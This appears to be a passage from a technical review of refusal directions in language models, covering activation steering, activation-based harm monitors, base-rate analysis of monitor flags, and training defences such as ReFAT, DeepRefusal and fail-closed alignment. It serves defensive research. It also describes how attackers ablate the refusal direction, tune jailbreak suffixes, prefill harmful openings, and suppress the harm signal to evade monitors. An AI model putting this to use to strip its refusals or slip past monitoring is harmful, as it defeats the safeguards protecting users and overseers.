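Hosting also lets a company add safeguards outside the model. Anthropic, for example, screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts (Newsroom America, 2026). Z.ai also added systems that screen requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, but critics told Baptista and Chen that such protections are harder to enforce after people download a model. Someone running the model on their own computer can leave out any separate filter.

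Hosted models remain exposed to jailbreak prompts. An attacker could also tune an adversarial suffix on an open model and try it on a hosted one, though Arditi and colleagues say it is unclear from the evidence whether such suffixes transfer. In Fasano and colleagues' tests, the simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 all failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Those tests covered the model and its safeguards together, so they don't establish that refusal is harder to remove from Claude itself. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, the external filters would no longer protect it, and the thief could look for a refusal direction as in any open model.

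## Steering refusal and detecting harmful requests at run time

A model's operator can use its activations to defend it as well as to attack it. While the model processes a request, the operator can strengthen the refusal signal to steer the model towards refusing. The operator can also measure how strongly the activations indicate that the request is harmful, and act on the result. Both methods run as added code and leave the weights unchanged, so the operator can switch them on or off at any time, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

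### Refusing only on a condition

The simplest defence adds the refusal direction to the model's activations on every request. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, tried this on three open models, using seven existing jailbreaks on 100 harmful questions. The models refused nearly all of the jailbreak prompts, but they also refused harmless requests, as in the steering experiments on different kinds of refusal. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 4% of the safe questions in XSTest, down from 92%.

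Conditional activation steering (CAST) adds a refusal vector only when a check using a second vector, the condition vector, flags the request. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built the two vectors from different data. For the refusal vector, they attached typical refusing and complying openings to the same 100 everyday instructions and found the main direction in which the activations differed. Because the instructions were the same, this vector should contain little information about harm. For the condition vector, they compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, covering 45 categories, with everyday instructions.

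At run time, the software changes an activation **a** to

**a** + *gc***r**

where **r** is the refusal vector, *c* sets the strength and *g* is a switch, either 0 or 1. The software sets the switch by measuring how closely the activation aligns with the condition vector and comparing the result with a threshold. Lee and colleagues searched for the threshold that best separated their training prompts. The search also chose which side of the threshold counts as harmful, because harmful prompts sometimes have the lower alignment. Once a request trips the switch, the software adds the refusal vector at every later step.

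The table gives refusal rates on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests that Lee and colleagues had not used to build the vectors.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained heavily for safety, refused 88.4% of the same harmful requests and 3.0% of the harmless ones. CAST brought three models with weak safeguards close to these rates without any training.

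An operator can also combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. Reversing a condition makes the model refuse everything outside one subject, which could suit a health assistant. Reversal worked better for subjects that differ sharply from the rest. For example, a model restricted to hate speech refused other subjects more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions.

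The harmless requests in the table were everyday instructions, which are easy to distinguish from harmful ones. When Sheng and colleagues ran CAST on school mathematics problems, all three of their models scored zero, which they attribute to the condition vector flagging the problems as harmful. A threshold that separates harmful prompts from everyday instructions may classify an unfamiliar kind of request either way. More varied harmless examples might have prevented this, so the zeros are stronger evidence against this condition vector than against conditional steering in general.

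### A push that vanishes on harmless requests

AlphaSteer calculates a separate steering vector for each activation instead of turning steering on or off. Suppose activations held three numbers, and the third was always 0 on harmless requests and about 2 on harmful ones. The software could add the refusal vector multiplied by half the third number. If the refusal vector is (3, 4, 0), the harmless activation (2, −2, 0) is unchanged, while the harmful activation (5, 2, 2) becomes (8, 6, 2). If an activation's third number is 1, the software adds half the refusal vector.

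The general form is

**a** + *c***MPa**

The matrix **P** removes every part of the activation that harmless requests use. The remainder lies in the null space of the harmless activations, which corresponds to the third number in the example. Sheng and colleagues then fit the matrix **M** by least squares so that it turns what remains of a harmful request into the refusal vector. In a real model, harmless activations vary at least slightly in most directions, so the researchers treat the least-used directions as unused. As a result, the push on a harmless request is only approximately zero.

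The table compares this method with the two simpler ones. XSTest figures are the share of safe questions answered, and GSM8K figures are the share of school mathematics problems solved.

| Model | Steering | Jailbreaks stopped | XSTest | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48% | 92% | 81% |
| | Every request | 100% | 4% | 65% |
| | CAST | 81% | 90% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 92% | 91% | 84% |
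| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 21% | 97% | 96% |
| | Every request | 100% | 72% | 1% |
| | CAST | 67% | 94% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 25% | 82% | 79% |
| | Every request | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| | CAST | 73% | 76% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98% | 79% | 79% |

AlphaSteer stopped nearly as many jailbreaks as steering every request did, and lowered the score on either test of usefulness by at most three points. Its weakest result was on Llama, which refused only 63% of requests written in cipher. If a harmful request produces an activation that lies entirely within the range harmless requests use, **P** deletes all of it and the model is not steered toward refusal. Sheng and colleagues note that they did not test reasoning models or larger models.

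*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) sets the steering strength with a single number for each token, which lets an operator see which tokens triggered it. It reports a better trade-off than AlphaSteer in all three models tested. It also reports that AlphaSteer lost the most performance on Qwen 2.5 7B, where AlphaSteer's own paper found almost no loss. CAST fared similarly when Sheng and colleagues tested it. In both cases, the developers of a newer method had configured the older one. These methods are sensitive to their settings, so the rankings are less certain than the finding that selective steering works better than steering every request.

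### Removing false refusals

Steering can also make a model refuse fewer harmless requests, if researchers can find a direction for these false refusals that is separate from the one for justified refusals. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, collected harmless requests that models tended to refuse. They computed a false-refusal vector by taking the average activation on these requests and subtracting the average on ordinary harmless requests.

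Ablating this vector from Llama 2 7B did eliminate false refusals on one test set, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 2.3% to 46.1%. The vector evidently still contained much of the ordinary refusal direction. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the overlap before ablating:

**w**′ = **w** − (**w**·**u**)**u**

Here **w** is the false-refusal vector and **u** is the ordinary refusal direction, with length 1. If **u** were (1, 0) and **w** were (0.6, 0.8), the corrected vector would be (0, 0.8). Ablating the corrected vector leaves an activation's projection on **u** unchanged. With this ablation, Llama 2 7B answered 3.1% of harmful requests in the same test. It also answered 65.6% of the harmless requests it was prone to refuse, up from 14.8%.

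The table gives the results for all five models. The harmful requests come from JailbreakBench. The harmless ones come from OR-Bench-Hard, a test of false refusal that was also the source of the prompts for the vector.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5% → 5% | 60.9% → 74.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4% → 6% | 27.3% → 47.6% |
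| Llama 2 7B | 3% → 5% | 14.8% → 65.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2% → 4% | 5.5% → 26.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5% → 5% | 4.7% → 30.5% |

Scores on general knowledge and science questions fell by about one point at most. The gains were less consistent on false-refusal tests whose data had not been used to compute the vector. On a hard selection of XSTest questions, Llama 2 7B improved from 13.6% to 42.4%, but Gemma improved by only 1.5 points. On a third test, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B each got slightly worse. The vector probably captures some triggers of false refusal better than others.

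An operator who wants a less cautious model can adjust the trade-off by removing only part of the overlap. Ablation then also weakens ordinary refusal slightly, and the model becomes more likely to answer ambiguous requests, such as how to cut the head off a fish.

### What steering a feature costs

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found large side effects when they strengthened a single sparse autoencoder feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, although this might seem less disruptive than adding a whole direction. To choose the feature, they listed those that were active while the model refused one harmful request and tested which of them increased refusals. They then held the best one at a fixed high value on every prompt.

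| Measurement | No intervention | Safety system prompt | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Success rate of Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU score | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K score | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

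Under strong steering, the MMLU score fell close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal does not explain the loss. The steered model gave more wrong answers and chose option C far more often than any other. A written instruction to consider safety worked better against Crescendo than either level of steering and barely affected benchmark scores, though it stopped fewer of the single harmful requests.

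O'Brien and colleagues also strengthened a feature for Western philosophy, to test whether refusal features are especially entangled with general ability. This could lower the scores even more, and it led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to stay high, whatever it represents. Llama 3.1 8B also lost about nine points on MMLU when steered towards refusal, so the problem is not specific to Phi-3. The autoencoder for Phi-3 was fairly small, and a larger one might offer more precise features. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags the prompt as suspicious, the same remedy CAST uses.

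### Reading the harm signal

Conditional steering includes a monitor that determines when to steer. An operator who trusts the monitor can use it without steering, by stopping the response to a flagged request or sending the request for review. Monitoring doesn't change the model's activations, so a request that isn't flagged gets the same answer it would have got without the monitor.

Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built on the harmfulness signal, uses the activation at the last token of the request. It labels the request harmful if this activation is closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests than to the cluster of answered harmless ones. The researchers compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate guard model from Meta, on jailbreaks that had succeeded against the monitored model.

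Persuasion prompts surround a harmful request with arguments for answering it. Latent Guard identified 75% of them as harmful in Qwen 2, while Llama Guard 3 identified 17.8%. This fits the finding that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harm signal in place. The gap is not typical, since Zhao and colleagues describe the two detectors as comparable across jailbreaks in general, with Latent Guard sometimes better. These prompts were also all harmful, so the 75% doesn't measure how often Latent Guard flags harmless requests. It did often recognise harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

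Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. The models became more compliant, but the harm signal at the end of the request stayed largely the same, so Latent Guard kept working. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could still detect harmful requests after a customer had trained refusal away. This stability may not extend to other training. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues found that three dedicated guard models, including Llama Guard, could lose the boundary between harmful and harmless content after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data. They were specialising the guard models themselves for new tasks. Because Latent Guard shares its network with the model it monitors, ordinary specialisation of that model could also weaken it, and this should be tested.

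Reading activations also takes less computation than running a separate guard model, because an internal monitor reuses numbers the chat model has already computed instead of processing the whole text again. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Safety From Within* that their internal detector, SIREN, is much more efficient than guard models that generate a written verdict, and generalises better to unfamiliar benchmarks. It can also check an answer while the model is still writing it.

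### Steering and monitoring on the same signal

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) compared the two approaches directly in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A jailbreak that leaves the prompt unchanged and acts only on the answer lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

Adding the harm direction back at every token raised refusals to 83% at the best setting, but the model also refused 40% of harmless requests. At weaker and stronger settings, the model either refused indiscriminately or stopped writing coherent text. A classifier that read harm from the end of the prompt flagged every harmful request and none of the harmless ones.

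The perfect score does not show that the classifier withstands jailbreaks, because it read the activations before the jailbreak had any effect. As Kwon points out, the test measured only how well the classifier separates ordinary harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones, which is easy when both come from the same sources as the training data. On XSTest, the classifier wrongly flagged 12% of the safe questions. Its average score for harmful requests fell from 0.97 on familiar wording to 0.49 on XSTest's wording, just below the threshold of 0.5. Training on a second source of harmful prompts raised that average to 0.89, but it also raised the false alarm rate on the safe questions to 64%.

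Kwon's other experiments show that steering fails less badly when it is better targeted. Adding the harm direction only while the model was answering restored 48% of refusals and made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests. Steering the whole prompt seems to do more damage because it alters how the model represents a harmless request. Kwon got better results by taking the average difference between the model's activations while refusing normally and while complying under attack, and adding this vector early in the answer. The model then refused about 75% of harmful requests, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 12% to 18%. Computing the vector requires having seen the attack beforehand, so the vector may not help against a new attack.

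Detecting harmful requests is easier than steering refusal. A monitor only needs a signal that differs between harmful and harmless requests, even if that signal has little effect on whether the model refuses. Steering needs a direction that changes whether the model refuses and disturbs little else, so a direction that works very well for monitoring can work poorly for steering.

### How many flags are correct

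A detection rate and a false-alarm rate don't reveal how often a flag is right, because that also depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

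Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are correct, or about 9%. Catching all 100 harmful requests would leave that share at about 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Benchmarks with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts don't reveal this problem, and small benchmarks can't measure such low false-alarm rates. A monitor that flags none of 100 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%.

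Whether it is acceptable for only 9% of flags to be correct depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag ends the conversation, the monitor blocks about ten harmless requests for every harmful one, although that is only 1% of harmless requests, less than many chat models already refuse. If a flag bans the user, the monitor is unusable. A monitor that needs little compute makes more sense as a first stage that sends flagged requests to a slower, more careful check. A second check with the same error rates would pass on 90 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, so 90% of its flags would be correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if alarming words mislead both.

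### Attackers who target the monitor

The jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues tested had bypassed refusal, but an attacker who knows about the monitor would also try to keep the harm signal low. Some existing jailbreaks already do this without being designed to, including PAIR and CodeAttack, which Chua and colleagues tested. A monitor that read only the end of the prompt would probably miss many of these requests. Kwon likewise limits the guarantee to attacks that leave the prompt unchanged, and cites work in which monitors at the last token missed jailbreaks because the evidence of harm appeared at earlier tokens.

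A deliberate attack should do better than these accidental ones. An attacker could search for a suffix that weakens a request's signal along the harm direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues did for a refusal direction. The search requires access to the weights, so a company that hosts an open-weight model is more vulnerable than one whose weights are private. An attacker can download the same open-weight model, estimate the monitor's direction and test the attack offline. Against a private model, the attacker learns only whether each attempt was blocked. This feedback is slower but still useful, and an operator can reduce it by reviewing flagged requests later instead of blocking them at once.

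Monitoring the answer as well as the prompt would make evasion harder. Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal partly returns once the model starts to answer, so an attacker would have to keep the signal low throughout a harmful answer, with less control over the model's words than over the prompt. The signal recovered least under CodeAttack, so such a monitor most needs testing against requests hidden in code.

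## Training models to refuse when the direction is removed

Steering and monitoring protect a model only while someone runs the extra code. A developer can instead build protection into the weights by removing the refusal direction during training and teaching the model to refuse anyway. This ablation recreates the internal damage that researchers think jailbreaks cause, so the developer doesn't have to collect or generate jailbreak prompts.

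### Evidence that jailbreaks suppress one signal

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues introduced ReFAT in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024). Its premise is that very different jailbreaks all work by suppressing the refusal direction. They tested this premise with four attacks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B: GCG suffixes, PAIR's rewritten requests, hand-written templates from the web, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. For the attacks that succeeded, they subtracted the average activation on the original requests from the average on the jailbroken versions. In all three models, this difference pointed away from the refusal direction much more than chance would explain.

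They then took a model processing a successful jailbreak and reset the component of its activations along the refusal direction to the average for plain harmful requests. The attacks almost entirely stopped working, and the models still wrote coherent text. The reset would have changed nothing if the component had already been at that level, so the attacks must have lowered it. But the test doesn't show that they worked only by lowering it. A strong refusal signal makes models decline even harmless requests, so it could also override a jailbreak that worked in some other way.

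Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with a control. They used FlipAttack, which reverses the word order of a request, on a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra refusal training. The attack weakened the refusal signal by 96% and succeeded on 82% of requests. Restoring the signal lowered the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. The control rules out a general disturbance as the explanation, but the restored signal may have forced the model to refuse regardless of how the attack worked.

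### The ReFAT training loop

ReFAT fine-tunes an existing chat model in a repeating cycle:

1. Estimate the refusal direction at each layer with difference-in-means, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests from the training data.
2. Give the model harmful requests and, on a random share of them, remove the direction at every layer.
3. Adjust the weights to make a refusal more likely, both with and without the direction.
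4. Train on harmless requests paired with helpful answers, with no ablation.
5. After every four updates, estimate the direction again.

For a harmful request, training therefore increases

*p* × log P(refusal, direction removed) + (1 − *p*) × log P(refusal, direction intact)

where *p* is the share of requests that undergo ablation. Step 4 is there because a model could satisfy this objective by refusing everything. Step 5 is there because training changes the activations. With an outdated estimate, the model could pass by moving its refusal signal slightly, to a place where an attacker's fresh estimate would find it. The finished model runs normally, with nothing removed.

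ReFAT takes little compute because it uses averaging instead of a search. Ordinary adversarial training has to find an attack before the model can learn to resist it. One such method, R2D2, tunes GCG suffixes during training and needs 2,566 forward passes (runs of the model) and 6 backward passes (gradient calculations) per update. Two others search for harmful changes to a model's internal numbers and need 11 of each. ReFAT needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, about 1,000 times fewer passes in total than R2D2. Yu and colleagues report a 1,700-fold reduction, which matches the forward passes alone.

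The table gives attack success rates before and after ReFAT, averaged over three automatic judges.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% → 7.6% | 41.1% → 5.8% | 28.7% → 5.2% |
| GCG | 27.1% → 13.3% | 63.5% → 16.6% | 61.4% → 11.6% |
| PAIR | 29.9% → 11.5% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 38.4% → 8.8% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1% → 0.9% | 77.4% → 28.5% | 13.0% → 6.5% |
| Hand-written templates | 7.1% → 5.5% | 72.9% → 6.5% | 26.2% → 9.9% |
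| Refusal direction ablated | 53.3% → 10.4% | 85.6% → 21.1% | 92.8% → 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on the same data without ablation left the last row at 50.8%, 70.0% and 44.2%, so in Llama and Mistral most of the protection against ablation came from training with the direction ablated. In Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning accounted for about two-thirds of the protection. General knowledge scores changed by less than one point. Mistral answered 88.4% of safe XSTest questions, down from 92.4%, but fine-tuning without ablation caused the same drop. The other two models' XSTest results barely changed.

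The 10.4% for Llama 3 may be optimistic because the attack was weak. It worked on only 53% of requests in the undefended model, while two later studies reached about 92% on the same model. Yu and colleagues set the component to its average on harmless requests, much as Marshall and colleagues recommend, because setting it to zero had damaged the models in early trials. Differences in the judges probably also explain some of the gap.

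Ablation still affected how the trained Llama began its answers. When asked how to steal someone's identity, it opened with "The old 'don't do this' alert!" and then declined, so it no longer needed a stock opening to refuse. Some GCG suffixes still jailbroke the model, often by getting it to answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating the direction from more varied language. That may not be enough, because Wang and colleagues found that the English direction already works in many other languages.

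Training a model to withstand general disturbances to its activations evidently doesn't make it robust to losing the refusal direction. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* examines a version of Llama 2 7B trained against untargeted disturbances. The training made refusal more concentrated, with two directions accounting for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless requests, up from 54%. With its own refusal direction ablated, the trained model refused 17% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the original, a difference within the margin of error.

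### DeepRefusal and random ablation

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, changed the exercise in three ways. Their method, DeepRefusal, computes one direction before training and keeps it fixed, because directions they re-estimated during training were unstable. It also removes the direction at random places:

**a** − *qm*(**a**·**u**)**u**

Here *q* is chosen at random for each layer and *m* for each token, and each is either 0 or 1. The direction is removed only when both are 1, which happens a quarter of the time if 0 and 1 are equally likely. On any one request, some parts of the model can still use the direction and others can't, so the model is trained to recover from many patterns of partial removal. Some training examples also give the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then refuse, an idea Xie and colleagues took from Qi and colleagues.

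The table gives attack success rates before and after DeepRefusal.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates | 7.0% → 0.0% | 7.6% → 0.0% | 82.8% → 1.5% | 10.6% → 0.0% |
| CodeAttack | 87.1% → 0.2% | 49.0% → 0.0% | 86.5% → 73.5% | 89.6% → 0.0% |
| GCG | 24.0% → 2.0% | 34.0% → 6.0% | 82.0% → 8.0% | 46.0% → 0.0% |
| Ablation with a direction from before DeepRefusal | 92.5% → 0.4% | 90.4% → 0.0% | 94.8% → 0.0% | 78.9% → 1.3% |
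| Ablation with a newly estimated direction | 92.5% → 0.2% | 90.4% → 36.9% | not tested | 78.9% → 0.0% |
| Harmful opening supplied | 86.8% → 0.4% | 30.1% → 0.0% | 95.8% → 0.2% | 17.5% → 0.0% |

Xie and colleagues report that the training reduced attack success by about 95%, though adding up the rates in the table gives about 91%. Most of the remaining successes come from two cases. The first is CodeAttack, which still worked on Mistral. The second is Llama 2, where attacks using the old direction no longer worked but those using a newly estimated direction succeeded 36.9% of the time, a weakness to be expected when a model is trained against a fixed direction. The defence held in Llama 3 when Xie and colleagues erased directions found by other methods, including the gradient search used to find concept cones.

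They also retrained Llama 3 with parts of the method missing or changed.

| Version of DeepRefusal | GCG | New direction ablated | Harmful opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Without harmful openings | 50.0% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Without ablation | 50.0% | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| Direction re-estimated during training | 14.0% | 75.8% | 76.2% |

The second row is the most direct test of ablation as a stand-in for jailbreaks. A model trained only with the direction removed resisted ablation perfectly, but half of the GCG attacks on it succeeded. Some of its resistance did carry over to other jailbreaks, since CodeAttack succeeded only 5.2% of the time. GCG apparently has effects that ablation doesn't imitate, and stopping it took both kinds of training.

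The last row conflicts with ReFAT, which also re-estimates its direction and greatly reduced ablation success in the same model. The run in the last row may have gone wrong, because harmful openings succeeded 76.2% of the time, even though training on such openings without any ablation had cut the rate to 3.0%. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results, so ReFAT's numbers come from its original paper.

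DeepRefusal's results also depend on how often it ablates the refusal direction during training. When each random choice to ablate had a probability of 0.3, an attack that ablated a new direction in Llama 3 still succeeded 73.5% of the time. At 0.5, the attack succeeded 3.3% of the time. Over-refusal rose from 20% of harmless test requests with no ablation to 28.5% at 0.5 and 49.5% when the direction was always ablated. Xie and colleagues say that their method doesn't significantly increase over-refusal, but they give no rate for the undefended models. Llama 3 kept its general knowledge score, but it lost three points on school mathematics and its conversation quality score fell from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10.

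### Fail-closed alignment

Engineers call a system fail-closed if it stays safe when a part breaks, like an electric lock that stays locked in a power cut. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models fails open, because losing one direction is enough to make them comply. Their method tries to give a model several signals that can each trigger a refusal.

One training method works in rounds. The first round finds a refusal direction with Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search, removes it at every layer and token, and trains the model until it refuses harmful requests again. The second round finds a direction in the retrained model, removes both directions, and trains again. By the tenth round, the model has to refuse with ten directions removed. ReFAT, by contrast, removes only the current direction, so a model could return to a direction it had used earlier.

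Suppose activations held three numbers and the first two directions were (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The weighted sums of these directions are exactly the vectors whose third entry is zero. Removing both directions turns an activation of (4, 3, 2) into (0, 0, 2), so any new refusal signal has to use the third number. In general, removing the directions found so far turns an activation **a** into **a** − **QQ**ᵀ**a**, where the columns of **Q** are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as those directions.

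The training data consists of 5,000 harmful requests paired with the model's own refusals and 4,700 harmless requests paired with its own answers. On the harmless requests, training penalises any change in the model's next-word probabilities. Llama 2 was an exception because it already over-refused and would have learned to keep doing so. Coalson and Hong's models learned from their own refusals, which usually begin in similar ways, so varying the openings, as Labunets proposed, is probably not the only way to spread refusal over more directions.

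They tested five models on six jailbreaks: the four that Yu and colleagues used, FlipAttack, and a set of persuasive rewrites. They later added Granite 4.1 8B, a more recent model. The table gives the average success rate of the six jailbreaks and the share of 50 safe XSTest questions that each model answered.

| Model | Jailbreaks, undefended | Jailbreaks, DeepRefusal | Jailbreaks, fail-closed | XSTest, undefended | XSTest, DeepRefusal | XSTest, fail-closed |
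|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 72% | 60% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 2.5% | 1.1% | 98% | 34% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 7.4% | 4.6% | 100% | 62% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 94% | 72% | 96% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 46.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 94% | 38% | 100% |

Over the first five models, jailbreaks succeeded 1.6% of the time against the fail-closed models, compared with 3.3% for DeepRefusal and 2.1% for latent adversarial training, the best of the other defences. The gap to latent adversarial training could be due to chance, but the fail-closed models answered more of the harmless requests. Coalson and Hong report that these models answered 88.5% of them, averaged over XSTest and everyday requests that almost no model refuses. On XSTest alone, the average share answered fell from 92%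 to 80%. Scores on general benchmarks fell by half a point on average. The highest success rate for any attack on a single model was 21.5%, for FlipAttack on Gemma 2 9B.

There is good evidence for several working signals, though fewer than ten. In Llama 3, adding any one of three directions made the model refuse more than 90% of harmless requests, and adding either of two others had a weaker effect. The last five directions were almost inactive on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later training rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction captures.

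Erasing all ten directions together raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a version whose training removed just the newest direction in each round, the rate rose to 97%. That version also had several directions that could trigger refusal, but it evidently couldn't refuse without them. Jailbreaks weakened all five active directions in the fail-closed Llama 3 by 10% to 58%, and no attack came close to eliminating them all.

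The model was trained to refuse with those ten directions removed, so a harder test is to search the finished model for a new one. Coalson and Hong ran this test on four models, using both difference-in-means and the gradient search. Erasing a new direction worked on 2.5% of requests on average, compared with 75% in the undefended models and 12% after DeepRefusal. The worst case was 17%, for a gradient-found direction in Llama 3. For DeepRefusal, they measured 16% in Llama 3 and 1% in Llama 2 with difference-in-means, whereas Xie and colleagues had found 0.2% and 36.9%. Because the two teams' results for the same defence differ so much, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

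Each update takes about two forward and two backward passes, roughly double the compute of ordinary fine-tuning. Training runs for ten rounds, but most of the benefit had appeared after four or five rounds.

### What each method assumes about the attacker

| Method | Damage simulated in training | Attacks left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | The current direction, removed at every layer | Removal of several directions; harmful openings |
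| DeepRefusal | One fixed direction, removed at random layers and tokens; harmful openings | Directions estimated after training |
| Fail-closed alignment | Every direction found so far, removed at every layer and token | Harmful openings |

None of the three methods simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude that attack. The methods are therefore best suited to hosted models, where users can only send prompts. An attacker with the weights can also keep looking for directions. The searches of the finished fail-closed models erased one new direction at a time, but a patient attacker could collect several, as the training did. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) tests its own defence against a multi-phase adaptive attack.

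In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) propose abliteration-resistant tuning, which removes the most damaging direction it can find at each step and trains the edited model to make harmful answers less likely. To test it, they tried many different edits to the model on each request and counted the attack as successful if any edit worked. The tuning reduced attack success from 93% to 49% in Gemma 3 1B and from 99% to 65% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the Gemma model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Attack success remained much higher than with the other three methods, but the attacker had many more attempts, so the difference doesn't show that the training was worse.

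### Jailbreaks that ablation does not imitate

ReFAT's premise that jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction fits some jailbreaks better than others. In Chua and colleagues' tests, DAN suppressed the refusal signal, as Yu and colleagues would predict, but PAIR suppressed the harm signal instead. Coalson and Hong, who averaged over all layers, found that PAIR weakened the refusal direction too, so Chua and colleagues' result may be specific to the late layers they describe. The token position may also matter, because Yu and colleagues computed their direction at the last token of the user's turn, close to where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect harm more than refusal. ReFAT may therefore partly train a model to refuse when the harm signal is missing, which would help explain its success against PAIR.

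*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) argues against a universal mechanism. It uses classifiers to predict from a prompt's activations whether a jailbreak will succeed, and finds that nonlinear classifiers transfer between layers better than linear ones. It concludes that the relevant features are nonlinear and vary by type of attack. Accurate prediction doesn't show that these features cause the jailbreak, so this is weaker evidence than the restoration tests.

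*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that refusal has several components. A model that learns to refuse without one direction may just rely more on components it already had. This would still help against jailbreaks that leave those components intact, but an attacker could look for them next. Fail-closed alignment is the only one of the three methods designed with this problem in mind.

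A jailbreak could also block a refusal that the model has already computed. Zhong and Li found that a compliant persona does this by stopping the late layers from expressing the refusal. Extra refusal signals would not help if they all had to pass through the same blocked step. None of the three papers tests this, but the closest evidence comes from attacks that supply the start of an answer, which can also work when the prompt has produced a normal refusal signal. These attacks succeeded 84% to 88% of the time against the fail-closed version of Llama 3, even though it could refuse with ten directions missing. The rate was at most 5.5% in the two Gemma models and Qwen, so the weakness is not inherent to the method. Coalson and Hong suggest that some models also need training with harmful openings.

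## Reshaping the refusal signal and protecting it from later changes

ReFAT and fail-closed alignment train a model to refuse without its refusal direction. A developer can instead change the refusal signal itself, by spreading it out, tying it to the model's recognition of harm, or hiding it from anyone who tries to measure it. The signal also needs protection after release, because fine-tuning a model for a harmless task can accidentally weaken its refusals.

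### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. They fine-tuned three chat models on refusals with three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. When asked about faking email addresses for phishing, a retrained model explains what email spoofing is, declines, and then describes the harm phishing does. Each answer opens with its topic, so the refusals no longer share a first word, which Labunets thinks is what makes the signal narrow.

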